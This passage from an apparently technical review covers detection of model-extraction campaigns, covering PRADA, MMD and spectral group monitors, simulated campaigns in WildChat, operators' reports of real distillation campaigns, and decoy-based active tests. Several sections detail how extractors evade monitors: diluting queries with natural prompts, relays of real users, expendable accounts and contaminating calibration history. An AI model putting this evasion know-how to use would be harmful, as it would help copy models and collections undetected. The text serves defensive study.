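An extractor who sends unaltered photographs leaves no such trace. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) points out that PRADA applies only to attackers who synthesise queries from images of the kind the model was built for. *D-ADD* (2025) found that PRADA barely reacted to natural images from a different dataset, even at a mixing ratio of 30%. PRADA also misses some synthetic queries. In *ES Attack* (2020), it detected none of 300,000 images generated in an attack on a digit classifier.

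*FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) retested PRADA on four image tasks. With batches of 500 queries, PRADA caught 97% to 100% of batches from two attacks that alter images, but only 0% to 39% from four attacks that use natural or generated images. The 39% is weak evidence of detection, because PRADA also flagged 36% of ordinary batches on that task. On traffic signs, it flagged at most 1% of batches from three of the four attacks, compared with 9% of ordinary batches. It did somewhat better on skin-cancer images, catching 23% to 34% with 1% false alarms. With batches of 50 queries, it raised no alarms on any task.

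### Comparing a window with past traffic

PRADA assumes that ordinary queries have one particular statistical shape. An operator can avoid that assumption by comparing new traffic directly with old. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, do this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a general measure of how far apart two sets of samples are. Their detector takes a window of queries, which may come from one account or from many, and works in five steps:

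1. The detector computes an embedding of each query and scales it to a standard length.
2. A kernel k(x, y) scores the similarity of two queries. It is largest when their embeddings coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. Liu and colleagues average four such kernels, which differ in how quickly the score falls.
3. The detector draws a batch of past ordinary queries, as large as the window, and computes

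 MMD² = (average k within the window) + (average k within the batch) − 2 × (average k between the two).

If both sets come from the same distribution, the result is zero on average. It grows when queries resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set.
4. It repeats the comparison with 20 batches and averages the results to get the window's score.
5. It flags the window if the score exceeds a threshold. The operator sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of results from comparing 1,000 pairs of ordinary batches, so calibration needs no examples of attacks.

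A 95th-percentile threshold should give about 5% false alarms, but Liu and colleagues measured 0.3%. The rate was lower because the threshold comes from single comparisons, while each window's score averages 20 of them and is therefore less noisy. When they scored each window against a single batch, false alarms rose to 5.3%.

The formula also implies that if an extractor sends a share ρ of the window's queries and the rest are ordinary, the two distributions differ by ρ times as much as for a pure attack, and MMD² is on average ρ² times as large. Random noise in MMD² shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n for a window of n queries. If the extractor's share halves, the detector therefore needs a window about four times as long, which is another form of the square-root law. In tests on five pairs of query sources, windows with 5% attacking queries triggered the alarm 1.2% of the time at 100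 queries and 74.4% of the time at 1,500.

### Fourteen pairs of query sources

For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues assembled fourteen pairs of query sources, one attacking and one ordinary. For each pair they tested windows of 1,500 queries, with 50 purely ordinary windows, 50 purely attacking ones and 50 at each of several mixtures, and they repeated everything with three random seeds. They also adapted six other detectors to the same embeddings and calibration data, and the table shows three of these beside MMD. Mahalanobis distance measures how far queries lie from the centre of ordinary traffic, allowing for its spread in each direction. SEAT, from 2021, counts pairs of unusually similar queries.

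| Detector | False alarms | Power, 5% share | Power, 10% share | Power, 25% share | Power, pure attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

MMD had far fewer false alarms than the others and still caught every window in which the extractor supplied a quarter of the queries. At a 5% share, MMD and Mahalanobis distance can't be ranked from the table because their false-alarm rates were very different. On some pairs, Mahalanobis distance was plainly better. When the ordinary queries were news articles, it caught 98.7% of windows with a 5% share at a 0.7% false-alarm rate, while MMD caught 28% with no false alarms.

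Without the adaptation to this test, PRADA did even worse. Liu and colleagues note that it was originally reported to have 100% detection and no false alarms on images. On text, it flagged 49.0% of attacking streams and 51.6% of ordinary ones. The adapted version flags a window whose distances are too regular or too irregular, and mixing ordinary queries into an attack can put the distances between those extremes. On one pair, it caught every pure attack but none of the windows in which half the queries were ordinary.

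MMD's results at the 5% share also vary widely around the average, from 4% to 100%. The cause is fairly clear from eight of the fourteen pairs, which use an attack on text classifiers and question-answering models. One version of the attack sends strings of random words, and the other sends real sentences from Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues tested both against the same four sets of ordinary queries.

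| Ordinary queries | Power against random words, 5% share | Power against Wikipedia sentences, 5% share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 88% | 53% |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences to compare) | 65% | 11% |
| SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles) | 86% | 4% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions with Wikipedia passages) | 91% | 4% |

Real sentences were harder to detect than random words in every row, and power was lowest on the two datasets that are themselves built on Wikipedia. Even at a 10% share, power was only 61% and 51% on those datasets, compared with 100% in the other two rows. MMD loses most of its power at low shares when the extractor's text comes from roughly the same source as other users' text.

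### Adaptive extractors and contaminated history

Liu and colleagues also tried two ways of choosing queries to evade MMD. They used MeaeQ, an attack that takes its queries from Wikipedia, against a model that labels film-review sentences as positive or negative. One variant penalised sets of queries with a high MMD score, and the other favoured queries close to what the detector accepts. At a 5% share, power fell from 84% to 70% with the first variant and 78% with the second. At 10% or more, the detector still flagged every window.

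Evading the detector lowered the student's accuracy from 76.4% to about 67% with both variants. Since guessing gets about half of the labels right, the extractor lost about a third of the attack's gain over guessing. But this was a weak test of mimicry, because the extractor was apparently still choosing among Wikipedia sentences. An obvious way to imitate a user who submits film reviews is to submit real ones, which are easy to find and might well train a better student. Liu and colleagues call the test representative rather than exhaustive, and say that a stronger attacker could paraphrase queries or choose from a larger pool.

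A second test mixed attacking queries into the past traffic that the detector treats as ordinary. The table shows how often the detector then flagged windows containing different shares of attacking queries.

| Attacking share of the past traffic | Clean windows flagged | 5% windows flagged | 10% windows flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
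| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

These numbers follow from the formula for MMD². If attacking queries make up a share f of the history and a share ρ of the window, the expected score is proportional to (ρ − f)², so only the size of the gap between the shares matters. A gap of 5 percentage points gets a window flagged about 60% of the time, whether the window or the history has the larger share, and a gap of 10 gets it flagged about 90% of the time or more. With no gap, the detector flags almost no windows.

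A false-alarm rate of 63% would reveal the contamination only if clean windows were still arriving. If an extractor had supplied 5% of all traffic since before calibration and carried on at the same rate, every new window would match the history, and the operator would see almost no alarms until the extractor stopped.

### One detector, two attacks

In October 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues published *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a broader benchmark of extraction from language models. Two of the three researchers who developed the MMD detector also worked on it. The benchmark tested MMD, PRADA and SEAT on the queries of two attacks. The simpler attack, SeqKD, draws its queries from a fixed pool. Prompts that people sent to real chatbots make up 80% of the pool, and the rest are questions from public datasets. The other attack, QEDKS, generates its own queries.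 In this test it expanded three seed questions into 498 queries made from templates and 499 follow-ups.

| Detector | SeqKD windows flagged | QEDKS windows flagged | Ordinary windows flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

The SeqKD result also applies to three other attacks in the benchmark, LoRD, SODA and GAD, because they send the same queries from the same pool and differ only in how they train the student afterwards. A monitor that checks only queries can't distinguish the four attacks, so it would miss them all.

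The test was small. Each attack supplied 20 windows of 50 queries, so 5% is a single window. Only four ordinary windows were held out, and zero false alarms in four is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 50%. The windows were also much shorter than the 1,500 queries MMD needed to detect diluted attacks, though in this test every query in an attack window came from the extractor.

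Liu, Zhao and colleagues don't say where the ordinary queries came from, which greatly affects how to interpret the 0%. If they came from the same pool as SeqKD's, the two distributions were identical, and no detector could have flagged SeqKD more often than it raised false alarms on ordinary queries. If they came from other people's chatbot conversations, the result is stronger evidence that an extractor can hide by reusing public prompts.

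It is unclear how much less a student would learn if the attacker hid this way. With one pair of models, the student trained on SeqKD's natural queries averaged 61.1% across six tests, and the one trained on QEDKS's conspicuous queries averaged 59.1%. With another pair, the SeqKD student averaged 57.6% and the QEDKS student 63.3%. Accuracy is also a rough measure of what the student learned. With the first pair, the SeqKD student scored 60.7% after 100 queries and 60.5% after 10,000, so much of its score probably reflects what it could do before training.

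### Why the high scores fit the bounds

A detector's power can't exceed its false alarm rate, α, plus the total variation distance between records of extraction and records of ordinary use. Detecting every extraction with 0.3% false alarms is consistent with this limit if the two query distributions differ substantially, as they mostly did in the fourteen pairs. Liu and colleagues paired generated medical questions with medical conversations from a chatbot log; Wikipedia text with film reviews, news and hate speech; and SQuAD questions wrapped in a template with the same kind of questions unwrapped.

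A rough calculation shows how easy such differences are to detect over many queries. Suppose a crude rule recognises 90% of Wikipedia sentences and mistakes 10% of film reviews for them. If 5% of the queries in a window are Wikipedia sentences, the rule would flag 14% of the queries, compared with 10% if all were film reviews. That gives only 0.008 nats of evidence per query, but 12 nats over 1,500 independent queries, well above the 4.6 required for an alarm at α = 1%. An ideal test would therefore detect this campaign easily, so MMD's 59% average at a 5% share is far below the theoretical limit for pairs like this one.

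Yao and colleagues' own detector, FDINET, has the same problem more severely. It trains a classifier to recognise extraction, but on three of their four tasks the examples of "extraction" were held-out images from the dataset that two of the attacks used, so the classifier could succeed by learning to recognise the dataset. On the one task where the attackers' dataset overlapped with the ordinary one, it caught 80% and 82% of those two attacks in batches of 50, compared with 84% to 100% on the other tasks. Yao and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the overlap.

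The experiment's design also partly explains the low false-alarm rate. Liu and colleagues drew ordinary windows at random from the same dataset as the calibration history, so the windows contained no deadlines, no groups of users working on the same task and no change over time. They also reused queries heavily. SQuAD has just over 100,000 questions, and a fifth of each dataset was set aside for testing, so about 20,000 SQuAD questions filled 50 windows of 1,500, or 75,000 places. MMD raised about six false alarms in 2,100 ordinary windows, but those windows were far from independent and differed only through random sampling. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real traffic may drift and that the detector would then need recalibrating.

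### What a fair test would hold equal

A fairer experiment would draw honest users' and the extractor's queries from the same population, and let the extractor depart from it only as far as extraction requires. An extractor targeting a film-review classifier, for example, would send film reviews. The experiment would also need honest users who send unusual queries. A customer who began sending Wikipedia sentences to that classifier for a legitimate reason would trigger MMD exactly as often as an extractor sending the same sentences, and the fourteen pairs don't measure how common such customers are.

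Ordinary windows should keep their accounts and timestamps and come from a later period than the calibration history. The experiment also needs enough of them, since showing that a false-alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent windows with no alarms. Detectors should then run at the same measured false-alarm rate, which would settle whether Mahalanobis distance beats MMD at low shares.

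The extractor's gain also has to stay fixed. An attack that sends random words is easy to catch, but an extractor who can train an equally good student on natural sentences has no reason to use it. Liu and colleagues' evasion test reports both power and student accuracy for three versions of one attack, but it covers a single task and lets the accuracy fall. To compare attacks properly, researchers would let each one send as many queries as it needs to reach a given accuracy and measure how often the monitor catches it first.

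## Real traffic logs and operators' reports

The closest available test to that fair one uses WildChat, the public log of ChatGPT conversations behind several figures given earlier. Khilar inserted simulated campaigns into the log and tried to detect them. WildChat's users wrote on real dates and for their own reasons, so the traffic reflects the deadlines, crowds and changing habits missing from the fourteen pairs. Companies and US agencies also described real campaigns in 2026. All of this evidence concerns models rather than document collections.

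### Campaigns inserted into WildChat

Khilar developed the monitors on about a million English messages from 98,331 hashed IP addresses, sent between April 2023 and April 2024. Khilar tested them on the last 24 weeks but kept changing them after seeing the results, which makes those results look better than they should. Khilar therefore froze every setting, wrote down 13 predictions and ran the monitors once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, with all thresholds set from the preceding 31 weeks. Khilar published all 184 predictions logged during the project, including the 74 that failed.

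Counting each IP address as one account is a rough approximation, because people in the same office may share an address and one person may use several. Khilar also left out the least active addresses, which would probably include those of a patient extractor trying to avoid notice.

A simulated campaign took over 50 accounts and sent about 1,640 queries a week through them. Each colluder sent as many queries as a typical user, so none stood out by volume. Three kinds of campaign matter most here:

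- A dataset campaign sends problems from MetaMathQA, a public set of computer-generated maths questions.
- A diluted campaign sends half MetaMathQA problems and half real users' prompts.
- The least detectable campaign sends only real users' prompts, chosen so that half of them concern mathematics. It is the reweighted version of ordinary traffic that theory identifies as hardest to detect.

In the frozen test, an alarm counted as a detection only if the monitor stayed silent on the same window without the campaign.

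MMD performed much worse on weeks of real traffic than on the randomly sampled windows of the previous section. Khilar's version was meant to have a 1% false alarm rate, but on the development weeks it flagged 11.6% of campaign-free windows while catching 60% of dataset campaigns. Monitors that scored accounts separately caught at most 1% of these campaigns.

### Finding accounts that deviate together

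Khilar's own monitors look for a group of accounts whose queries are jointly unusual. The basic version has five steps:

1. It summarises each account's queries as a fingerprint, a list of numbers that records which topics the account keeps returning to.
2. It compares the fingerprint with the previous four weeks' traffic and keeps only the deviation, so an interest in something that is always popular doesn't count as unusual.
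3. It compares every pair of accounts and picks out the group whose deviations line up most strongly.
4. It measures how tightly the group's queries cluster around a broad topic, relative to how tightly they cluster as near-duplicates.
5. It raises an alarm if this score exceeds the 99th percentile of scores from past weeks.

The fourth step is there because ordinary groups often send near-copies. A group that shares a topic without repeating itself gets a high score.

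Dilution cut the basic version's detection rate on the development weeks from 85% to between 21% and 24% when half of the colluders' queries were natural. The third step causes this drop because it gives more weight to accounts with larger deviations. One person who asks only about chemistry homework can then outweigh many colluders who each ask some maths questions.

Khilar's remedy, hollowed selection, compares only the direction of each account's deviation, not its size. Natural prompts make a colluder's deviation smaller, but fifty accounts that each devote half their queries to maths still deviate in the same direction. Another version, multi-outlier selection, scores up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score.

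### Results on the untouched weeks

The table shows how often each monitor raised an alarm in the frozen test. The volume scan is a much simpler monitor that looks for topics with unusually many queries.

| | Basic | Hollowed | Multi-outlier | Volume scan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Dataset campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% | 61% |
| Diluted campaign | 0% | 57% | 0% | 37% |
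| Least detectable campaign | 0% | 4% | 0% | 10% |
| Random real prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honest benchmarking, ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% | 46% |
| Honest benchmarking, three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% | 46% |

All three group detectors, which Khilar calls spectral, caught dataset campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with the same range under a second embedding model. Hollowed selection also caught diluted campaigns, at a rate of 50% to 57% over three random draws of the campaign, 89% with the second embedding model, and 96% when the window included every account that had sent at least five queries that week. The other two group detectors caught no diluted campaigns in any of these settings. The volume scan flagged 6% and 11% of ordinary windows in the other two settings, so its 37% is less impressive than it looks.

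The false alarm rate was 1.9%, nearly twice the intended rate. All the false alarms fell in two or three of the 17 weeks, so the long-run rate could easily be quite different.

The least detectable campaign mostly escaped because its scores were usually too low to pass the threshold. Even so, hollowed selection scored a random campaign window higher than a random ordinary one 97% of the time. Some of this signal probably comes from how Khilar built the colluding accounts, because accounts filled with random real prompts also outscored ordinary windows 88% of the time. Such accounts combine messages from many people, so they lack the favourite subjects that a real person has.

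Ordinary users also became more coordinated between the two periods. In the development weeks, the strongest alignment among real accounts was 1.14 times as high as after Khilar shuffled the queries among accounts, and in the untouched weeks it was 2.22 times as high. Multi-outlier selection caught about 40% of diluted campaigns in the development weeks but none in the untouched weeks, because the colluders no longer outscored the most distinctive ordinary groups. A monitor may therefore stop working even if extractors don't change anything.

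### When colluders are rare

The simulated campaigns were also very large relative to the total number of accounts. Fifty colluders made up at least a fifth of the accounts in the main frozen test, and about a tenth to a fifth when the window covered all of the week's accounts. A large commercial service might have 100,000 accounts or more.

Khilar tried smaller shares on the development data and found no usable detector at 2.5% or below, because either the false alarms were too frequent or the monitor missed the campaigns. In populations that combined several weeks of traffic, thresholds set in advance produced false-alarm rates of 14% to 90%.

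A further experiment suggests why. Khilar pooled accounts from across the year and hid the same 50 colluders in increasingly large groups of them. The basic detector's power fell from 100% among 250 accounts to zero among 10,000. But the colluders' own score, calculated with prior knowledge of which accounts they were, stayed above the threshold at every size. The detector was picking the wrong accounts even though the evidence was still in the log.

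Multi-outlier selection fixed much of this, finding 93% to 100% of undiluted campaigns among up to 10,000 accounts. However, that result used thresholds chosen with the test data, which an operator would not have. With thresholds set in advance, the best false-alarm rate was 5%, at which the detector caught only 3% to 10% of diluted campaigns. Pooling accounts from different weeks also breaks up groups that were active at the same time, so detection would probably be harder in a real population of 10,000.

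Finding colluders is much easier if the operator already knows some of them. Given 30% of them, Khilar recovered 96% to 100% of all colluders by looking for the accounts most closely aligned with the known ones. This result also relied on favourable thresholds and on knowing the size of the campaign. Still, a shared payment card that exposes 15 of 50 accounts could help more than a better statistical test.

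### Honest benchmarking and contaminated history

The honest benchmarkers in the table are the evaluators described earlier, who were running GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems. Hollowed selection flagged a group of ten such accounts in every week, so it was more likely to flag them than to flag a diluted extraction campaign. It flagged a group of three only about a third of the time, because it responds to many accounts behaving similarly at the same time. In the development weeks, tests covering many school and university subjects set off the basic detector only 2% to 7% of the time.

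The basic detector caught campaigns of human-written maths questions in 94% of development weeks and campaigns of computer-generated ones in 79%, so it does not work by recognising machine-written text.

An alarm can be quite informative as a lead for a human reviewer. When the basic detector detected a campaign on the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged were colluders, though these made up only 12% to 31% of the campaign. An extractor can exploit this by sending its most distinctive queries through a few expendable accounts. When five accounts were used this way, the basic detector flagged those five and none of the other 45, while hollowed selection still flagged about half of the others.

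A campaign that grew slowly during the calibration weeks reduced detection far more. Hollowed selection fell to 32%, as reported earlier, while multi-outlier selection fell from 89% to zero and the basic detector from 80% to 2%. Khilar tested one remedy on the development weeks, comparing traffic with a reference frozen before the campaign began. This raised the share of these campaigns that the basic detector caught from 12% to 44%, but false alarms rose to 5.2%.

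### What evasion costs the extractor

Khilar trained small models on the prompts and answers that each campaign would have collected, to find out what an extractor loses by hiding. The main student was SmolLM2-360M, an open model with 360 million parameters, which solved 3.5% of GSM8K problems before training. The table shows how many percentage points it gained.

| Campaign | 1,000 queries | 3,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
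| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset | 7.5 | 10.4 | 15.9 |
| Diluted | 3.9 | 7.6 | 12.1 |
| Least detectable | not tested | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The natural prompts in the diluted campaign did not help the student learn maths, so diluting a campaign had roughly the same effect as halving it. The least detectable campaign ran short of real maths prompts. The extractor's pool held only 2,933 of them, so at 10,000 queries the campaign had to repeat them and use most of its queries on other topics.

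An extractor might avoid the shortage by writing its own natural-looking prompts. Khilar had a small language model rewrite maths problems in the style of real users, but a classifier recognised nearly all the rewrites. A campaign built from the most convincing ones evaded every detector on the development weeks and gained 4.4 points from 3,000 queries. That is 42% of the dataset campaign's gain, and no other campaign that evaded every detector kept more.

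The 42% figure is rough because it comes from one student, one benchmark, two training runs and 400 test problems. A gain of 4.4 points on those problems is about 18 more correct answers, and by a simple calculation, sampling error alone could move it by about 3 points either way. The answers came from datasets and logs, not from a live model. The model that wrote the disguised prompts had only 1.5 billion parameters. A current frontier model could surely imitate users better, so a capable extractor might keep well over 42%.

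Some students learned about as much when their extraction queries were diluted with natural ones to hide them. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the student mentioned earlier that already had the skill, gained exactly as much from 100 prompts when half of them were natural. A larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gained 12.0 points on a harder maths test from 1,000 undiluted queries and 11.4 from 1,000 diluted ones. Companies that have run campaigns of many millions of exchanges presumably expected their models to keep learning from the later ones, but that doesn't show whether their models were students of this kind.

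When hiding greatly reduces an extractor's gains, the extractor may do better by not hiding. A dataset campaign typically set off its first alarm after one week, or 1,640 queries. Khilar estimates that the student model would have gained 8.8 points by then, twice what the best covert campaign gained from 3,000 queries. The extractor would keep the answers it had already collected even if the operator then closed its accounts. Under a stricter rule, which kept the probability of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, the basic detector took three weeks to raise an alarm, by which time the student would have gained 12.7 points.

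Weekly testing could be just as late for a document collection. At five passages per query, 1,640 queries can return up to 8,200 passages. An extractor that chose its queries well could copy most of a collection of that size before the first weekly test.

### What exposed real campaigns

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a campaign to copy the reasoning of Google's Gemini model in languages other than English. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. The per-account rates in the table are calculated from the operators' totals.

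| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Per account per day | Evidence the operator mentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, February report | not given | over 150,000 | unknown | identical patterns, shared payment methods, coordinated timing, request metadata |
| Moonshot, February report | hundreds | over 3.4 million | unknown | metadata matching senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax, February report | not given | over 13 million | unknown | metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its product plans |
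| Gemini campaign | not given | over 100,000 | unknown | an instruction about the language of the model's reasoning |
| Alibaba, May to July | over 3,500 | over 151 million | up to about 860 at the peak | a fixed prompt in every request |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | about 280 | none specified |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 13 | none specified |
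| Moonshot's relay, ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 6 | none specified |

Much of the evidence in the February cases came from account and network data. Anthropic says it identified the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, with some help from other firms that had seen the same behaviour. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. Moonshot used several kinds of account, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

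Noticing a campaign is a different task from identifying who ran it. A monitor could not learn a researcher's name from maths questions, but the questions might still have raised the first suspicion. Anthropic says the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use, but doesn't say whether it noticed this before or after linking the accounts. Google says its systems recognised the Gemini campaign in real time, without specifying what they recognised. The reports therefore show that operators catch some campaigns, but not how many they would catch from queries alone.

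Alibaba's fixed prompt is the clearest example of evidence in the queries. Khilar writes that this prompt linked the accounts. Anthropic confirms that the prompt was in each request but doesn't say that it exposed the campaign. An operator who knows such a prompt can find every account that uses it by text matching, but an extractor who knows this can vary the wording.

Khilar also argues that campaigns like Alibaba's are visible to monitors that track each account's message volume. Several hundred messages a day would be very unusual for someone using a chat window. But businesses that connect their own software to a model may send far more, so high volume is weaker evidence of extraction on that kind of service.

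In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also accused Chinese companies of large-scale extraction in a joint advisory. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China), according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice for US water utilities. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists the models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. Khilar cites the advisory's account of campaigns that switched automatically to another access route when one stopped working. Anthropic similarly says that Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after losing the first.

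These are allegations by the targets and their government. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called a similar White House claim "pure slander". Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and cites distillation in its case for controls on chip exports. Anthropic had also given the authorities technical evidence by February, so the advisory may not be fully independent confirmation.

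### Relays and resold conversations

Anthropic says that Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi model, but Moonshot forwarded their requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers and kept some of the exchanges for training. This relay is the hardest of these cases to detect from queries alone, because the requests came from people with real questions and each account sent only about six a day.

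The covert campaigns in WildChat gained little because natural prompts about maths were scarce. A relay doesn't have to find natural prompts, because its customers send them. If its accounts also behave like ordinary accounts, its queries follow the same distribution as ordinary use (law matching), and no test on the queries can tell the two apart.

Mixing many customers' questions in one account could still reveal a relay. The random-prompt accounts in WildChat are weak evidence of this, since they scored higher than ordinary windows, but no detector flagged them at its working threshold. The relay could also send each customer's requests through a separate account, which would remove most of the difference.

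Forwarding only valuable requests might also expose a relay, because it gives the relay's traffic an unusual mix of topics. Anthropic says that DeepSeek forwarded requests from selected users of coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. But many of Claude's paying customers use the same tools, so in this case the selection may have made the relayed traffic look more ordinary.

Both companies also ran a separate stage that made Claude reproduce reasoning it normally withholds. Few customers would send requests like that, so this stage may be much easier to detect than the relay. Anthropic doesn't say which it noticed first.

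Anthropic says it relies on metadata and signs of irregular activity to identify accounts tied to proxy services. It describes one reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. The logins came through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used, a link that an operator can find without reading any queries.

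Some extractors don't need to send queries. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of conversations with Claude from intermediaries that had saved their own users' exchanges. Those users would have asked the same questions anyway, so the sale doesn't change the query log. MiniMax allegedly set up its own access service through a shell company, apparently to collect such conversations.

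### Campaigns that nobody reported

These reports can't establish a detection rate because they don't count the campaigns that operators missed. They probably overrepresent careless extractors, who reuse a prompt, a payment card or a network address. Anthropic stresses that it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, which gave it "unprecedented visibility", so it had presumably found other campaigns at a later stage. Late detection may not prevent much, since Anthropic's research found that distillation can bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

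The campaigns in these reports all targeted models, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often people copy document collections. A university or hospital is less likely than an AI company to have staff who investigate copying. A copied collection can also stay on someone's disk instead of eventually appearing as a rival product, as a copied model may.

Relays are probably a smaller threat to a private collection than to a general model. To run one, the extractor needs people who want answers from that particular collection, and most of them will ask about the same popular documents. Saved conversations also give poor coverage of the less popular documents.

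## Why changing what is returned can reveal what watching cannot

A monitor cannot detect a relay from the query log if the relay sends ordinary users' questions in ordinary proportions. But the log records only how accounts behave when the service answers normally. Two accounts with matching logs may react differently to an unusual answer, and an operator can test this by giving both accounts such an answer. The theory of these tests applies to both document collections and models, because it depends only on how an account's behaviour changes with the answers it receives.

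### Evidence from reactions

Suppose the operator picks each response u at random, with probability q(u), from a short list that includes the normal answer. The account then takes an action y, such as sending a follow-up question. Let P0ᵘ be the distribution of y when an ordinary user receives u, and P1ᵘ the distribution when an extractor does.

The exchange (u, y) has probability q(u)·P0ᵘ(y) with an ordinary user and q(u)·P1ᵘ(y) with an extractor. The factor q(u) cancels in the likelihood ratio, because the operator chose u without knowing who was asking. If an extractor is present, each exchange therefore supplies an average of

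Σ q(u)·D(P1ᵘ‖P0ᵘ)

nats of evidence, and detection takes about ln(1/α) divided by this sum.

A passive operator always gives the normal answer. If the extractor matches ordinary use, the relative entropy for that answer is zero, and so is the sum. If the operator adds one response to which extractors and ordinary users react differently, the sum becomes positive. The ceiling of α + TV still holds, but the operator has changed the two distributions used to calculate TV.

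Normal service also varies a little, through outages, updated documents and the generator's random wording, so a passive operator can learn something from how users respond to these accidents. But if an outage happens during exam week, the operator may not be able to tell whether queries changed because of the outage or because of exams. This confusion is less likely when the operator chooses changes at random, because they then coincide with other events only by chance.

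### Choosing the next experiment

Wald's sequential test takes observations as they come. Chernoff's *Sequential Design of Experiments*, first published in 1959, also let the experimenter choose which observation to make next. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (2014) identifies this choice as the difference between Wald's problem and Chernoff's, which is now known as active hypothesis testing.

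*Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1973) explains how to choose each experiment. The experimenter assumes that the hypothesis that currently looks most likely is true, and runs the experiment with the largest relative entropy against the alternative. This is repeated after each result until the evidence is strong enough to stop. As the penalty for another observation shrinks relative to the penalty for an error, no other procedure can do substantially better in one case without doing far worse in another.

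Chernoff's original proof assumed that every available experiment was informative. That assumption fails here, because returning the normal answer reveals nothing about an extractor who matches ordinary use. Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli (2012), in *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing*, removed the assumption by having the test occasionally choose an experiment at random, regardless of the evidence so far.

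They also showed that, with two hypotheses and a fixed, large number of observations, repeating the single best experiment does as well as any adaptive scheme. An operator therefore doesn't need randomness to gather evidence efficiently. Randomness has other uses, such as making the tests hard to anticipate and, in the throttling test described below, controlling false alarms without a model of normal traffic.

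These results concern long series of observations. Chernoff concedes that his method gives an estimate based on a few results as much weight as one based on many. In simulations with error rates of about 5%, a rival method did better, apparently because Chernoff's could choose uninformative experiments early on. An operator who wants to judge an account on a dozen tests would face the same problem. The theory of Nitinawarat and colleagues also assumes that each reaction depends only on the latest response, but a user who has wasted an hour on one false lead may ignore the next. *Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations* (2013) extends the theory to some kinds of dependence on the past.

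### Secret inputs in control systems

Control engineers have used the same idea against intruders who fake normal behaviour. Mo and Sinopoli (2009), in *Secure control against replay attacks*, considered an attacker who records a system's sensor readings during normal operation, then replays them while sending harmful commands. They compared this to replaying a security video during a break-in. Because the recorded readings are genuine, a passive monitor may find nothing wrong with them.

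The defence adds a small, secret random signal to the controller's commands. Live readings respond to the current signal, while replayed readings contain the response to an old one. Suppose each reading is the secret signal plus independent noise with twice the signal's standard deviation. Live and replayed readings then have the same distribution, so a test on the readings alone detects a replay no more often than its false-alarm rate, α. A test that compares each reading with the signal just sent gains about 0.14 nats of evidence per replayed reading. At α = 1%, it detects the replay after about 33 readings.

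In June 2009, Candido and Hutchinson proposed a similar signal in *Detecting Intrusion Faults in Remotely Controlled Systems* to detect an intruder who replaces the operator's commands. Their method fails if the intruder can read the signal as it is sent, and it adds noise to the system. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, optimise the resulting trade-off between control performance and detection.

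A retrieval operator is in a weaker position than an engineer monitoring a machine. Engineers can often work out how a machine should respond to a command, but an operator has to learn from experience how people respond to an odd answer. A working machine also responds every time, so a missing response is strong evidence of an attack. It is weaker evidence in retrieval, because most people ignore much of what an answer contains.

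### Following a decoy

A decoy is false or inert material placed where an extractor is likelier to pursue it than an ordinary user. Suppose some answers mention a document that doesn't exist. Ordinary users ask about it 1% of the time, and an extractor who wants every document does so 20% of the time. The formula used earlier for the cost of an unusual share of queries gives the evidence per encounter:

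d(20%|1%) = 0.2 ln(20) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.99) ≈ 0.43 nats.

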